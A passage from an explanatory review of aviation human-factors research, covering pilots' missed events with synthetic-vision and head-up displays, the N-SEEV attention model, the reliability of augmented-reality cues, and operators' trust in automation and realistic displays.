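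Hooey and colleagues acknowledge that differences between studies could mislead in this way, for example, if the pilots in head-up studies had more experience. But the highway-in-the-sky result has some support from outside the pooled studies. Iani and Wickens cite two experiments from 2000 in which these displays reduced pilots' monitoring of events elsewhere.

The head-up result is less certain. Wickens and colleagues separated the same data by how surprising each event was, and found that pilots with a head-up display missed more of the later events than pilots without one (40% against 28%). Pilots with a head-up display missed the first, most surprising event less often (37% against 48%), though this difference was not significant. The researchers suspect the first-event result arose because some of the pilots without a head-up display were flying with a highway-in-the-sky on the instrument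 panel. If so, the comparison makes head-up displays look better than they are.

The significance tests also treat the events as independent, although some pilots contributed several. A pilot who rarely looks outside will tend to miss all of their events, so the tests understate the uncertainty.

Many of the studies tested one pilot flying alone. If a second pilot looked out independently and also missed 45% of outside events, both would miss the same event about 20% of the time. Two pilots in one cockpit are unlikely to be independent unless the crew assigns one of them to look outside, because the same display or problem can occupy them both.

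Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2010) list two more limits in the full NASA report on the work, *Identification of Pilot Performance Parameters for Human Performance Models of Off-Nominal Events*. All the data came from simulation studies, and the events belonged to one class, which excluded any that a pilot could recognise only by piecing together several clues. A terrain picture that slowly drifts out of line with the ground might well be one of the excluded events, and the pooled figures don't show how often pilots would catch it.

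The team had hoped to include real accidents, but in nearly all the relevant reports the pilots eventually noticed the problem, and flight recorders seldom show when they did. Pilots in service might do better or worse than those in simulators, because they have more at stake but less reason to expect a surprise.

### N-SEEV

Wickens and colleagues wanted to predict miss rates for cockpits that nobody had built yet. Their computer model, called N-SEEV, first predicts where a pilot looks and then works out whether the pilot notices an event. The letters after the N stand for salience, effort, expectancy and value, which together determine how strongly each place in the cockpit attracts the eye:

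attraction = (a × salience) − (b × effort) + (c × expectancy) + (d × value)

The letters a to d are weights that set how much each term counts. *Salience* is how much a place stands out from its background. A flashing red light is more salient than a grey aircraft on a grey runway. *Effort* is the work of moving the eyes, which grows with the distance between displays, and it has a minus sign because it discourages looking. *Expectancy* is how often the pilot expects something to change at that place. *Value* is the priority of a task multiplied by the relevance of that place to the task. For example, the outside view has high value for avoiding another aircraft because it is highly relevant to that task and the task has a high priority.

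Whether the model adds or multiplies its terms matters for rare events. A pilot may not expect a truck on the runway at all, although seeing one would be very valuable. If expectancy were multiplied by value, the product would be zero and the model pilot would have no reason to look. With addition, the model pilot still looks sometimes because avoiding a collision is valuable. Byrne and Kirlik (2004), in *Integrated Modeling of Cognition and the Information Environment*, tested both versions in a laboratory scanning task and found that addition predicted people's gaze better.

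The N stands for noticing. The program places an event in the scene while a simulated eye moves around the cockpit, pausing twice a second. The program counts a miss if the eye does not reach the event within 7.5 seconds. It repeats this 1,000 times for each cockpit, and the share of misses is the predicted miss rate.

A simplified calculation shows how a modest change in where pilots look can make them much more likely to miss an event. In 7.5 seconds the eye pauses 15 times. If each pause has a 10% chance of landing on the event, the chance that all 15 miss it is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. If a new display lowers the chance per pause to 5%, the miss rate rises to about 46%. The full model also accounts for how far from the event the eye is pointing.

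The researchers represented a highway-in-the-sky by raising the expectancy and value of the main attitude display to their maximum of 1.0. Without the highway, they set the expectancy to 0.4 and the value to 0.3, and gave the outside view a higher value. They therefore assumed that the highway draws extra attention. The model can show that this extra pull would be enough to cause the additional misses, but not that the pull exists.

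The team compared the model's predictions with six miss rates from the pooled data, in three pairs: outside versus inside the cockpit, first event versus later ones, and with versus without the highway. The predicted and observed rates had a correlation of .73. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed rate, and four were within 7. The model correctly predicted the direction of the difference in each pair, but the observed effect of surprise was 2.7 times as large as predicted.

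The correlation of .73 is weaker support than it seems, because with only six points, unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in ten. The test was also not fully independent of the data. Wickens and colleagues write that they had no firm basis for the 7.5-second limit except that it gave the best fit, including the best correlation with the pooled miss rates.

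A conference paper from the same team, *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (2009), adds to the doubt. It gives miss rates of 55% for events outside the cockpit and 19% for events inside, while the journal article gives 23% and 41%. Yet its correlation, .72, is almost the same as the journal article's. The conference figures may be a mistake, because the paper's summary describes pilots as better at noticing rare events in the forward view.

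In N-SEEV, a miss is also mainly a failure to look in time. Kennedy cites studies of inattentional blindness in which people who missed an object had looked at it for about as long as people who noticed it. The model therefore suits a display on the instrument panel, which draws the pilot's eyes away from the window, better than a head-up display, where the pilot's eyes may already be pointed at the runway.

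The researchers then predicted that a pilot who had to watch a traffic display would miss 52% of surprising outside events, and 83% if the pilot was also dealing with an engine failure. Because the model fits the data so loosely, these numbers are more useful for identifying a worrying design than for estimating how often pilots would miss such events.

### Terrain, flight path or head position?

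A synthetic vision display may combine three things that could each cause misses: the terrain picture, a flight path drawn on it, and a position that makes the pilot look down. The pooled data can't separate the last two because all ten highway-in-the-sky studies showed the path on the instrument panel and none on a head-up display. Pilots with a head-up display, who don't need to look down, had a smaller increase in misses (9 percentage points, against 23 for the highway). This suggests that looking down explains part of the problem, but the two figures come from different studies with different symbols, so the comparison is rough.

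Iani and Wickens came closer to isolating the effect of the displayed flight path. Forty pilots, averaging 22 years old and 430 flight hours, made three curved approaches in a simulator. All saw the same synthetic terrain, but half followed a tunnel of green boxes drawn over it, while the other half read heading and altitude commands as text below the picture. During the last approach, a storm on a small map in the corner changed direction about 45 seconds before the pilots had to choose between two routes. Air traffic control also warned half the pilots in each group by radio.

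Pilots who had a tunnel noticed the storm more often than those without one, 12 out of 20 against 4 out of 20, not counting pilots who noticed only after the radio call. This suggests that tunnels do not simply capture attention. Pilots with a tunnel also flew more accurately, with an average error of 15 metres against 203 metres. When the storm was a serious threat, their flying became less accurate just after the storm changed course, which suggests that they had turned some of their attention to it.

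The likely explanation is that the tunnel made flying easier and left the pilots with attention to spare. But the storm was on a cockpit display, and checking the weather was part of their job. An aircraft outside the window is not on the display, and pilots have not been told to watch for it. The experiment therefore rules out the simple view that a tunnel makes pilots miss everything else, but it does not contradict the pooled result.

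The design also has weaknesses. The pilots did not report what they had noticed until after the flight. The tunnel group also had their instruments laid over the terrain, so having everything in one place may have helped them as much as the tunnel did.

When automation frees up attention, people do not necessarily use it to look out of the window. Kennedy analysed data from a NASA experiment in which 60 people landed a simulated aircraft by hand, with partial automation or with full automation. Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues describe what appear to be the same participants, none of them pilots, in *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*. A truck stood on the runway. People with full automation reported the lightest workload, but they did not detect the truck significantly more often than people flying by hand. People with partial automation were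 the most likely to detect it.

People with wider pupils, which can be a sign of mental effort, were also more likely to see the truck. This fits the idea that some involvement in the task helps people notice things, but results from people who don't fly may not apply to professional pilots. A better display also does not always make the task easier. In an A320 simulator, 12 pilots had a lower workload with a head-up display than with a head-down one, except in one engine-fire scenario, according to *Pilots’ Reactions to Different Types of Alerts When Using Head-Up Displays*.

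Eye tracking gives the best clue to the effect of the terrain picture by itself. Byrne and Kirlik analysed the gaze of three pilots making approaches to Santa Barbara in a simulated Boeing 757, with and without a separate synthetic vision screen. In poor visibility, the pilots spent about 20% of their looking time on the new screen. Most of this time came from other instruments, with the main flight display falling from 40% to 36% and the navigation display from 40% to 29%. Time spent looking out of the window hardly changed overall, from 2.9% to 2.6%, because there was little to see for most of the flight.

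Below decision height, the point at which a pilot must see the runway or abandon the approach, the share of looking time pilots spent on the window fell from 18% to 11%. An obstacle on the runway also matters most at this stage. With only three pilots, one person's habits could account for much of the difference.

Byrne and Kirlik attribute much of the screen's appeal to the altitude, speed and other symbols laid over the terrain. Pilots used it even early in the approach, when they almost never looked out of the window. It served as an extra set of instruments as well as a substitute window. If that is right, moving the symbols might change where pilots look more than making the terrain plainer would. Deutsch and Pew, in *Examining New Flight Deck Technology Using Human Performance Modeling*, reached a related conclusion using a computer model of the same task. In the model, merging the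 synthetic view into the attitude display restored the normal scanning pattern. Many current cockpits merge the two, so results from a separate screen may overstate how much the synthetic view changes scanning in those cockpits.

A detailed terrain picture can make the symbols on top of it harder to read. Researchers test this by measuring change blindness, the failure to notice a change when an interruption hides the moment it happens. In the usual test, a screen alternates between an image and an altered copy, with a blank screen in between, until the viewer finds the difference. McDermott Ealding and Stedmon used this method with images of flight displays in *Now you see it, now you don’t* (2018). Pilots typically took seven seconds longer to find the change with synthetic terrain than with a conventional display, and they made more errors. First officers did better than captains, possibly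 because more of them had trained on modern displays.

*Change Blindness in the Synthetic Vision Primary Flight Display* (Mayo, 2009) reports much less trouble. Twelve instrument-rated pilots searched images of a Garmin G1000 display, which Mayo treats as synthetic vision, and missed only about 3% of the changes. The study did not include a conventional display for comparison. The pilots may also have known the G1000 well, because Embry-Riddle, where Mayo ran the study, used it for instrument training.

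In both experiments, the pilots searched for a change in a still image of a display, so the results concern clutter in the picture, not objects missing from it. Mayo also gave each pilot up to 30 seconds to find a change, four times the 7.5-second limit in N-SEEV. The median time to find changes to the airspeed indicator was 7.8 seconds, so the shorter limit would have turned many of Mayo's detections into misses.

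## Do highlighted objects draw attention from the rest?

A synthetic view shows the terrain, and the pilot searches it for hazards. A cue, such as a box around a vehicle on the landing zone, marks a hazard so that the pilot looks at it sooner. But the pilot may also look less at the unmarked ground, because the lack of a mark suggests that nothing is there.

Looking less at unmarked ground can be sensible. If one landing zone in a hundred has a vehicle on it, and a detector marks nine vehicles in ten and nothing else, a clear screen lowers the chance of a vehicle from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. But if the designers trained the detector only on vehicles, a clear screen doesn't change the chance of fallen trees or cables, and a pilot who relaxes because the screen is clear is less likely to see them.

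### Soldiers and hidden targets

Much of the early evidence comes from the University of Illinois, where researchers tested symbols for soldiers' helmet displays. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), eight military and eight civilian participants searched surrounding images of hilly terrain for hidden tanks, soldiers and land mines while also monitoring information on the display. For half the targets, an arrow pointed the way and became a lock-on mark when the target came into view. Some scenes also contained a nuclear device, which had no cue. The researchers had told participants that reporting it took priority over the normal search.

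Cues helped participants find the ordinary targets but drew their attention away from the nuclear device. Participants were more likely to find targets they expected, regardless of priority. In the N-SEEV model's terms, the device's high value did not make up for its low expectancy. Participants found the device more often when the symbols stayed aligned with the terrain during head turns than when the symbols stayed in a fixed place on the display.

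Yeh and Wickens then varied how often the cues were right, in *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001). Sixteen military personnel flew a simulated unmanned aircraft and searched for targets camouflaged in the terrain. Cues marked some of the targets and were either always right or right 75% of the time. Yeh and Wickens's earlier conference paper, *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (2000), apparently covers the same experiment. It reports that only half the participants steered, while the others watched the route that someone else had flown, and that everyone also had a second task, relating the terrain they saw to where they were.

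Cues helped participants find expected targets, but a cue on one object made them less likely to notice an unexpected target in the same scene. Both effects were smaller with the 75% cues, probably because people who doubt a cue keep looking around. This slows them down when the cue is right but lets them notice other things. Sixteen participants are too few to estimate the size of either effect reliably.

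Less precise cues can have a similar benefit. *Head-Up vs. Head-Down* (Yeh, Wickens and colleagues, 2001) compared cues on a helmet display with cues on a hand-held one, and found that cues helped only slightly less when they were more than 7.5 degrees off. For a target 500 metres away, 7.5 degrees is an error of about 66 metres. The imprecise cues also lowered participants' trust, and these participants spread their attention more widely after the system unexpectedly failed.

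The 2001 experiment also compared two levels of terrain realism. More realistic terrain increased participants' reliance on the cues when the cues were reliable. However, in a doctoral dissertation on this research, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) concluded that realism did not directly influence trust and attributed its effect to the targets being harder to see in the more realistic scenes.

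These findings are compatible, because someone who can barely make out a camouflaged tank has more reason to follow an arrow, even if they trust the arrow no more than before. A designer who adds texture to a drawn landscape could therefore make pilots more dependent on cues without making the landscape any more convincing. (Whether operators put more trust in realistic pictures in general is a separate question.)

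### When the arrow points to the wrong object

More recent experiments have used augmented reality headsets. *Visual Search in Augmented Reality* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a cue helps when it is always right. Twenty-four people searched for one of 32 small toy-block models spread around half a room. They took an average of 10.2 seconds without a cue and 4.87 seconds with an arrow pointing to the target, and their error rate fell from 18.8% to 7.3%.

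The group then tested cues that were sometimes wrong. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) gave 56 psychology students a similar search with 48 models. On each trial, a student studied a picture of the target for five seconds and then searched unaided or with one of three aids: an arrow that pointed to the target, a small map of the room with the target highlighted, or a picture of the target that stayed in view but did not show its location.

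The aids were always right for half the students and wrong on two of every 12 trials for the other half. On those trials, a lookalike that differed in features such as colour and shape replaced the target, and the arrow and the map led to the lookalike. The correct answer was to report that the target was absent. The researchers had warned these students that the aids might be wrong.

| Aid | Correct answers when the aid was right | Correct answers when it was wrong | Average with two errors in 12 trials |
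|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% | 76% |
| Picture of the target | 80% | 43% | 74% |

Without any aid, students were correct about 65% of the time. The arrow also made them about 10 seconds faster than searching unaided, while the picture made them slower. By these measures, the arrow was the best aid, even with its errors.

But the arrow's advantage depends on how often it is right. If students behaved the same way at every level of reliability, the arrow would have to be right at least 77% of the time for them to give more correct answers with it than with the picture. In practice they would probably follow it less if it erred more often, as in the Illinois experiment, so this figure is only a rough guide.

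The average also does not reflect how serious the errors are. When the aid was wrong, students made a mistake 87% of the time with the arrow and 57% with the picture. If a mistake means firing at the wrong vehicle, a slightly higher average score may not be worth the extra mistakes.

Students took 41 seconds on average to correctly reject a wrong arrow and 11 seconds to accept it. Much of the time an arrow saves comes from not examining the object closely. A precise, reliable cue therefore speeds up the search but makes each error more dangerous, because the operator saves time by skipping the check that would reveal it.

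Warden and colleagues attribute the large drop in accuracy with the arrow partly to how compelling and immersive it is. But students did almost as badly when the map was wrong, even though it stayed in a fixed place in the headset and was much less immersive. A simpler explanation is that students using the arrow or the map had to remember what the target looked like, while those with the picture could compare it directly with the object. Some of the apparent automation bias may therefore have been difficulty remembering the toy blocks. A pilot who knows what a truck looks like would have less trouble recognising that a marked rock is not one, at least in clear air.

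In these experiments, the researchers decided in advance when a cue would be wrong. *Beyond the Wizard of Oz* (Raikwar, Mifsud and colleagues, 2024) instead used YOLOv5, a learned model that detects objects in images. The cues were always right for some of the 53 participants and right 88.9% of the time for others. People did much worse with the imperfect cues and often followed the wrong ones. NUI Lab, the group that did the research, writes that automation bias was "worse than we believed". This is the most direct evidence here on cues from a learned model, though the participants searched for objects while wearing a headset and were not flying or driving.

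### Wider scenes

Following a wrong cue and overlooking an object that has no cue are different failures. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, tested for both in three experiments, using a wide desktop screen, an augmented reality headset, and a virtual scene that people moved through. Participants searched for a routine object, usually with a cue, and also had to watch for a rarer, more important object that never had one.

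Wrong cues led to more errors than no cue. On the desktop screen, participants made errors on 24.7% of trials when the cue was wrong, 13.2% when they had no cue, and 2.8% when the cue was right.

The evidence that people overlooked uncued objects was much weaker. In all three experiments, participants made more errors on the important object when the routine one had a cue, but the difference was not statistically significant even when the results from about 120 people were combined. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 percentage point fewer errors to 10 points more, so the cue may have had no effect or one large enough to matter in a cockpit.

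The difference from the Illinois results may come from the tasks. The Illinois participants had a second task while they searched, and Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency predicts that attention will suffer most when tasks compete. Warden's participants only had to search, and they had studied the important objects beforehand, so the objects may not have been very surprising. A pilot landing in dust is more like the Illinois participants, because the pilot also has to control the aircraft and has no list of possible obstacles.

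*Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing* (2025) confirms that cues help in large scenes and that wrong cues do harm. Thirty-five people wore a headset and searched images of open terrain that filled 157 degrees of their view. A single reliable cue cut the average search by about 4 seconds and the error rate by about 19 percentage points. In some blocks, the cue pointed to the wrong place 17% of the time. The wrong place was empty ground and the target was elsewhere in the scene, so participants should have been able to reject the cue easily, but they still made more errors when it was wrong.

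Many targets lay outside the headset's field of view, which is only 43 degrees wide. The researchers therefore tried two cues at once, one showing the general direction and the other marking the exact spot. Participants made fewer errors with two cues than with one (5.0% against 7.4%), and wrong cues did about the same harm whether there was one or two. Warden's combined data had shown slightly more errors with two wrong cues than with one, so the extra cue may carry a small risk.

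Kelley, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Cueing While Visually Searching a 360 Degree Environment*, tested a harder search in virtual reality. Participants looked for ten targets among twenty distractors in the windows and doorways of buildings all around them. The best cue was a line from the centre of the person's view to the nearest target, which according to NUI Lab saved 7.47 seconds. The researchers chose virtual reality partly to ensure the cues were never wrong, so the experiment measures the benefit of correct cues without testing the effect of wrong ones.

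### How reliable must a cue be?

A cue that is wrong often enough is worse than no cue, but how often depends on the kind of error. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, studied this for the US Army's night vision laboratory. They asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in a series of computer-generated grassland scenes. Software placed tank icons over objects with 25% to 100% reliability. The errors were tanks without icons for one group and houses with tank icons for the other.

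Missing icons never made people worse at finding tanks than they were with no icons, even at 25% reliability. But even a fairly small share of false icons made people miss more tanks than they did with no icons, although every tank in those scenes had an icon. People with false icons were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as the group with missing icons, and twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank.

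The two groups also changed how they searched. As more icons went missing, people searched for longer and made up for the errors. As false icons increased, people spent less time on each scene, which Monfort and colleagues interpret as giving up. False icons did the most harm on distant tanks, which people could not easily check. The researchers conclude that no single level of reliability is enough for every task, and that cues for distant objects need to be more reliable than cues for close ones.

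Part of the difference between the groups may come from the design. Each level of reliability used 36 objects. In the group with missing icons, all 36 were tanks. In the group with false icons, some were houses, so at 25% reliability only 9 were tanks. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, regardless of the icons. At 85% reliability the groups had 36 and 30 tanks, so this matters less for the finding that a few false icons do harm.

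Differences between the experiments may explain why missing icons did no harm in Monfort's study, while people in the Illinois experiments overlooked objects without cues. Monfort's participants had practised with very unreliable icons and knew that many tanks might have none. They were also searching for more tanks like the marked ones, with no time limit. In Illinois, the unmarked object was rare and different from the marked ones. A missing mark is probably most dangerous when the system almost never misses an object, because the operator then has little reason to search the unmarked ground. If a detector overlooks one truck in a thousand landings, pilots also get almost no practice at finding trucks themselves.

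Designers can often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A typical detector gives each possible object a score and marks those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real vehicles but also marks more rocks and bushes. Monfort and colleagues note that some sensors under development would let soldiers adjust the threshold. A soldier who fears missing a threat has a reason to lower it, but the extra false marks could make them miss more threats. They might not notice the harm, because people in the experiment reported about the same trust in both kinds of faulty system, although they performed much worse with false icons. Monfort and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how far soldiers can adjust the threshold, or training them in what the adjustment does.

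## Do operators trust the picture over their own judgement?

Monfort and colleagues found with tank icons that people's trust ratings can be a poor guide to how a display affects their performance. Such ratings may not predict whether operators will follow a display either, because that also depends on how well operators think they can do without it.

### Trust against self-confidence

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied this choice with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, and they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their manual control. In a 1994 paper, Lee and Moray reported that people generally used the automation when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and took manual control when the reverse was true. Some people also used the automation more readily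 than others.

Suppose a helicopter pilot rates their trust in a synthetic view at 70 out of 100 and their confidence in landing by eye in haze at 85, so they land by eye. They then start using the display in haze because the helicopter's operator asks them to. After a year, the display is no better and the pilot's trust in it is still 70, but they have seldom landed in haze by eye and their confidence in doing so has slipped to 60. Given the choice again, they now follow the display, though a researcher who asked only about trust would find no change.

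Real people do not switch at an exact point. A smoother version of the rule uses an S-shaped curve, where T is trust, S is self-confidence and k sets how sharply people respond to the difference:

chance of following the display = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − S)))

If k is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the pilot's chance of following the display rises from 18% at the start of the year to 73% at the end.

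Following the display may be the safer choice if the pilot really has become worse at landing in haze. But a pilot who can still land as well as before has given up a good independent check on the display because they feel less capable than they are.

The rule also fits landing in a dust cloud. A pilot who can see nothing may put their chance of landing safely by eye at 10, so they will follow a display they trust at only 30. The comparison with the pasteurisation plant is inexact because an operator there has to choose between manual and automatic control of a pump, while a pilot in thin haze can use the display and the window together.

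### Too much trust and too little

Calibration is the match between an operator's trust in a system and what the system can do. Self-confidence can be well or badly calibrated in the same way. Operators who trust a system too much check it too little and follow its wrong outputs, while those who trust it too little leave a useful system switched off or waste effort watching it constantly.

The size of a calibration error matters less than whether it changes the operator's choice. Suppose a display correctly shows whether a landing zone is clear on 95% of approaches, and a pilot judging by eye is right on 70%. A pilot who estimates 80% for the display and 75% for their own eye is wrong about both but still chooses the display, which is the better source. Another pilot, who estimates 90% for the display and 92% for their own eye, is nearly right about the display but chooses to judge by eye.

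Trust can also be right on average and wrong when it matters. If a learned model's view is right 99% of the time in clear air and 60% of the time in fog, and one flight in ten is in fog, it is right about 95% of the time overall. A pilot whose trust is 95% in all weather has the average correct, but overestimates the view by 35 percentage points in fog, which is when they need it. (A display that marked its own uncertainty might help with this.)

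Most research on complacency concerns too much trust. *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths* (Brill, Rupert and Swanberg, 2017), a set of conference slides for accident investigators, argues that too little trust can be just as deadly. One of its two cases is the 2015 crash of a US Army Black Hawk in fog at night, which killed seven Marines and four National Guardsmen. The crew became disoriented shortly after take-off. They set up the automatic hover, which could have steadied the helicopter, but engaged it far too late.

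The crew may have hesitated because they distrusted the automation, but this is a guess. Disoriented pilots may not realise how badly they need help. Calling the delay "distrust" has the same weakness as calling a missed warning "complacency", because nobody measured either one before the crash.

The stronger case from Brill and colleagues is a system in the F-16 fighter that takes control when the pilot is about to fly into the ground. Engineers had been working on it since at least 1983, and pilots fiercely resisted it. By 2017 it had four confirmed saves. The researchers credit its eventual acceptance partly to extensive interviews with pilots and to a design that let pilots see what the system was doing.

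Operators are sometimes right to limit their trust in a system. *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2025) describes how airline pilots did not fully trust the first ground proximity warning systems, which US rules required from 1974. Those systems measured the height above the ground directly below and could not detect a mountain ahead. Engineers fixed this problem in the 1990s with an enhanced version.

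### Naive realism

People can also trust a display because it looks real. In *Naive Realism*, Smallman and St. John (2005) used that name for "misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays". In studies for the US Navy, they repeatedly found that people preferred realistic displays and expected to do better with them, but did worse.

They trace this faith to three false beliefs about eyesight: that it is easy, that it is accurate, and that it takes in the whole scene. Seeing feels effortless because people are unaware of the work the brain does. A designer who believes it really is effortless will think a lifelike picture needs no interpretation.

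Distance illustrates the accuracy problem. In a perspective picture of flat ground, widths shrink in proportion to distance, but depths shrink roughly with the square of distance. If two identical square fields are 2 and 4 kilometres away, the far one looks half as wide as the near one but only about a quarter as deep. According to Smallman and St. John, people assume that depth shrinks at the same rate as width. They expect the far field to look half as deep as the near one, so when it looks only a quarter as deep, they judge it to be half its true depth. The same mistake appeared in 71% of line drawings by a large sample of psychology students. People rarely discover it in daily life because it is negligible within arm's reach, where they can check their judgement by touch.

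Navy users preferred realistic three-dimensional miniatures of ships and aircraft to flat military symbols, but identified the flat symbols better. Because real aircraft look alike, the miniatures were harder to tell apart than the flat symbols, which were designed to be distinct. A miniature aircraft can also look the same whether it is descending or heading in a slightly different direction.

People overrate their ability to notice changes because they believe they see the whole scene. Smallman and St. John tested a plain table that listed important changes on a busy tactical display. It cut response times by as much as 80% and reduced misses to zero, but users had underestimated how much it would help. Participants did worse with a high-speed replay than with no aid, because they missed new changes while watching old ones, though many had expected the replay to be useful.

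Two later experiments tested the idea on terrain. People used displays with different amounts of realism to plan routes that hills would hide from view, and to judge such routes. They generally thought they needed more realism than they did. Less detailed terrain made it easier to see the overall layout of the ground, which they needed to find a hidden route. People with high spatial ability corrected their expectations just by doing the task, while those with low spatial ability needed explicit feedback on how they had done.

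These results apply only partly to synthetic vision. Most of the Navy tasks involved identifying objects, noticing changes or judging exact positions from above or at a distance, whereas a pilot uses a forward view mainly to avoid the ground. In a 2001 experiment, St. John, Smallman and their colleagues had found that perspective views were better for understanding shapes and flat views were better for judging relative positions. A lifelike picture might therefore help a pilot recognise a valley but mislead them about how far away its end is.

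### What NASA's pilots preferred

NASA tested synthetic-vision pictures of terrain with pilots in the early 2000s. Hughes and Glaab (2007), in *Terrain Portrayal for Synthetic Vision Systems Head-Down Displays Evaluation Results*, describe a simulator experiment with 27 pilots, from novices to veterans. The terrain was shown in a single colour, in bands of colour that marked elevation, or with satellite photographs. The points in the elevation grid were about 900, 90 or 30 metres apart. Some versions also had a "fishnet", a grid of equal squares drawn over the ground to help pilots judge distance.

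All 27 pilots ranked the displays without terrain last, and 26 preferred the finest grid for the photographic and elevation-coloured surfaces. They split almost evenly on realism, with 14 putting a photographic version first and 13 an elevation-coloured one. Several said they wanted to know where the ground rose and didn't care whether it was rock, dirt or trees. The photographs did slightly better when pilots imagined an emergency, because trees and buildings matter to someone choosing a place to land.

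None of these choices affected how accurately the pilots flew, but adding a highway-in-the-sky helped. With the plainest and coarsest terrain, it raised the share of time that pilots spent within the desired limits on an approach from 62.5% to 93.4%.

However, flying accuracy is a weak test of a terrain picture. The limits were on airspeed, heading, altitude and flight path, which a pilot can hold by watching the symbols alone. Detailed terrain did not noticeably disturb this kind of flying in the simulator, but the experiment does not show whether it helped pilots understand the ground.

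In *Terrain Portrayal for Head-Down Displays Flight Test*, Glaab and Hughes report a 2002 test in a Cessna 206 that hinted at a drawback of highly detailed terrain displays. Seven pilots flew in baseball caps with the brim pulled down to block the view ahead. While cruising and descending, they stayed within the limits about 97% of the time with most of the displays, but 92% with the most detailed photographic terrain. The difference was not statistically significant, and three pilots accounted for much of it. Glaab and Hughes suggest that the detail slowed the pilots' scan of the airspeed, altitude and heading.

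In *Spatial Awareness in Synthetic Vision Systems* (2007), Bolton, Bass and Comstock used a better test by asking pilots where the terrain was. Eighteen pilots watched 112 five-second clips of synthetic vision and judged the direction, distance and height of a point on the ground, and how long it would take to draw level with it. The three surfaces that led to the best judgements all had a fishnet. NASA's simulator pilots had disagreed strongly about the fishnet. Some found it helped with depth, while others mistook its lines for roads or rivers, and few would have paid much for it.

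| Choice | Preference of the 27 simulator pilots | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain or none | All ranked no terrain last | No measurable change in flying accuracy |
| Fine or coarse elevation grid | 26 preferred the finest | No measurable change in flying accuracy |
| Photographs or elevation colours | 14 put photographs first, 13 colours | No change in the simulator; a possible small loss with photographs in flight |
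| Fishnet or none | 17 put a version without it first | The best surfaces for judging terrain all had one (different pilots) |

The fishnet shows the clearest mismatch between preference and performance here, although the comparison is between two different groups of pilots. This isn't quite an example of naive realism, since many pilots who rejected the fishnet chose elevation colours, which are no more realistic.

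Pilots may not know how well they understand the terrain, which is more worrying for designers. Another analysis of the 18-pilot experiment found no correlation between pilots' errors and their ratings of their own awareness. Hughes and Glaab relied on similar ratings when they reported that adding terrain greatly improved pilots' awareness. In *Using Relative Position and Temporal Judgments to Identify Biases in Spatial Awareness*, Bolton and Bass looked for systematic errors in pilots' judgements and found that pilots can also be wrong in the same direction.

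Aviation Today's *Synthetic Vision Two Perspectives* (2005) describes displays that showed sketchy rather than realistic terrain so that pilots could see a sensor image through it. An outline over a live image also lets a pilot check whether the two line up, which a solid landscape would prevent. Yeh and Wickens found that realistic terrain made people depend more on cues without increasing their trust.

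### Does stated trust predict use?

If trust governs reliance, people who say they trust a system should use it more. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested this on 17 US Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. They used a desktop simulation with no view of terrain, much like the task in the 1993 complacency experiment. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, doing four jobs at once. They could hand any job to the automation at any time, or accept an on-screen offer of help when their performance dropped. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

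Aviators who were more inclined to trust technology in general also reported more trust in this automation. But neither kind of trust predicted how much they used it, and neither did its reliability. Their use depended more on the task. They handed over resource management in 59 of 68 cases and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept an offer of help when they felt overloaded.

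This is weaker evidence against the importance of trust than it may seem. With one trust score per person, a correlation among 17 people must be about 0.48 or stronger to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The aviators may also have needed more than ten minutes at each level of reliability to learn the difference. The experiment did not measure self-confidence either. In Lee and Moray's account, an aviator with high trust and even higher self-confidence works by hand, so trust alone need not predict what an aviator does.

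Ranes and colleagues also measured reliance as the time the automation was switched on, which does not show whether anyone was checking it. More use was associated with better scores but not with lower workload, which the researchers take as a sign that the aviators kept monitoring. The researchers recorded eye movements, which could have tested that idea, but did not include them in the analysis.

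In *Student Pilot Situational Awareness*, Kunii (2006) found that the student pilots who trusted technology most had the best situation awareness and those who trusted it least had the worst. Kunii had expected the most trusting students to do worst. Flight instructors tested awareness by asking each student six questions during a simulated electrical or engine failure, such as how long the battery would last. Kunii concluded that the trusting students knew their instruments well and had good reason to trust them.

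The study can't support much more than that suggestion, because it had only 29 usable results and the overall relationship between trust and awareness was not statistically significant. Students on more advanced courses also seemed to have more trust, so training may have raised both trust and knowledge. The simulator had conventional dials, and a question about battery life tests knowledge of the aircraft as much as awareness of the situation. Still, the result is a reason not to treat high trust as a sign of complacency, since an operator can trust a system because they check it often and find it right.

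Miller and colleagues surveyed 220 pilots between November 2024 and August 2025, and 52% said they trusted AI to assist with pilot tasks. Only 17% would trust an AI agent's decision as much as a human's, and 93% thought it important to be able to override AI. About 35% were confident that AI could make accurate and timely decisions on the flight deck. (The paper's text says 73%, which includes pilots who answered "neutral".) The survey has the same limits as other questionnaires. It also asked about AI in general, and its introduction gave ground proximity warnings as an example of simple AI, so the answers don't show what these pilots would do with a generated view of terrain in fog.

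### When the display and the senses disagree

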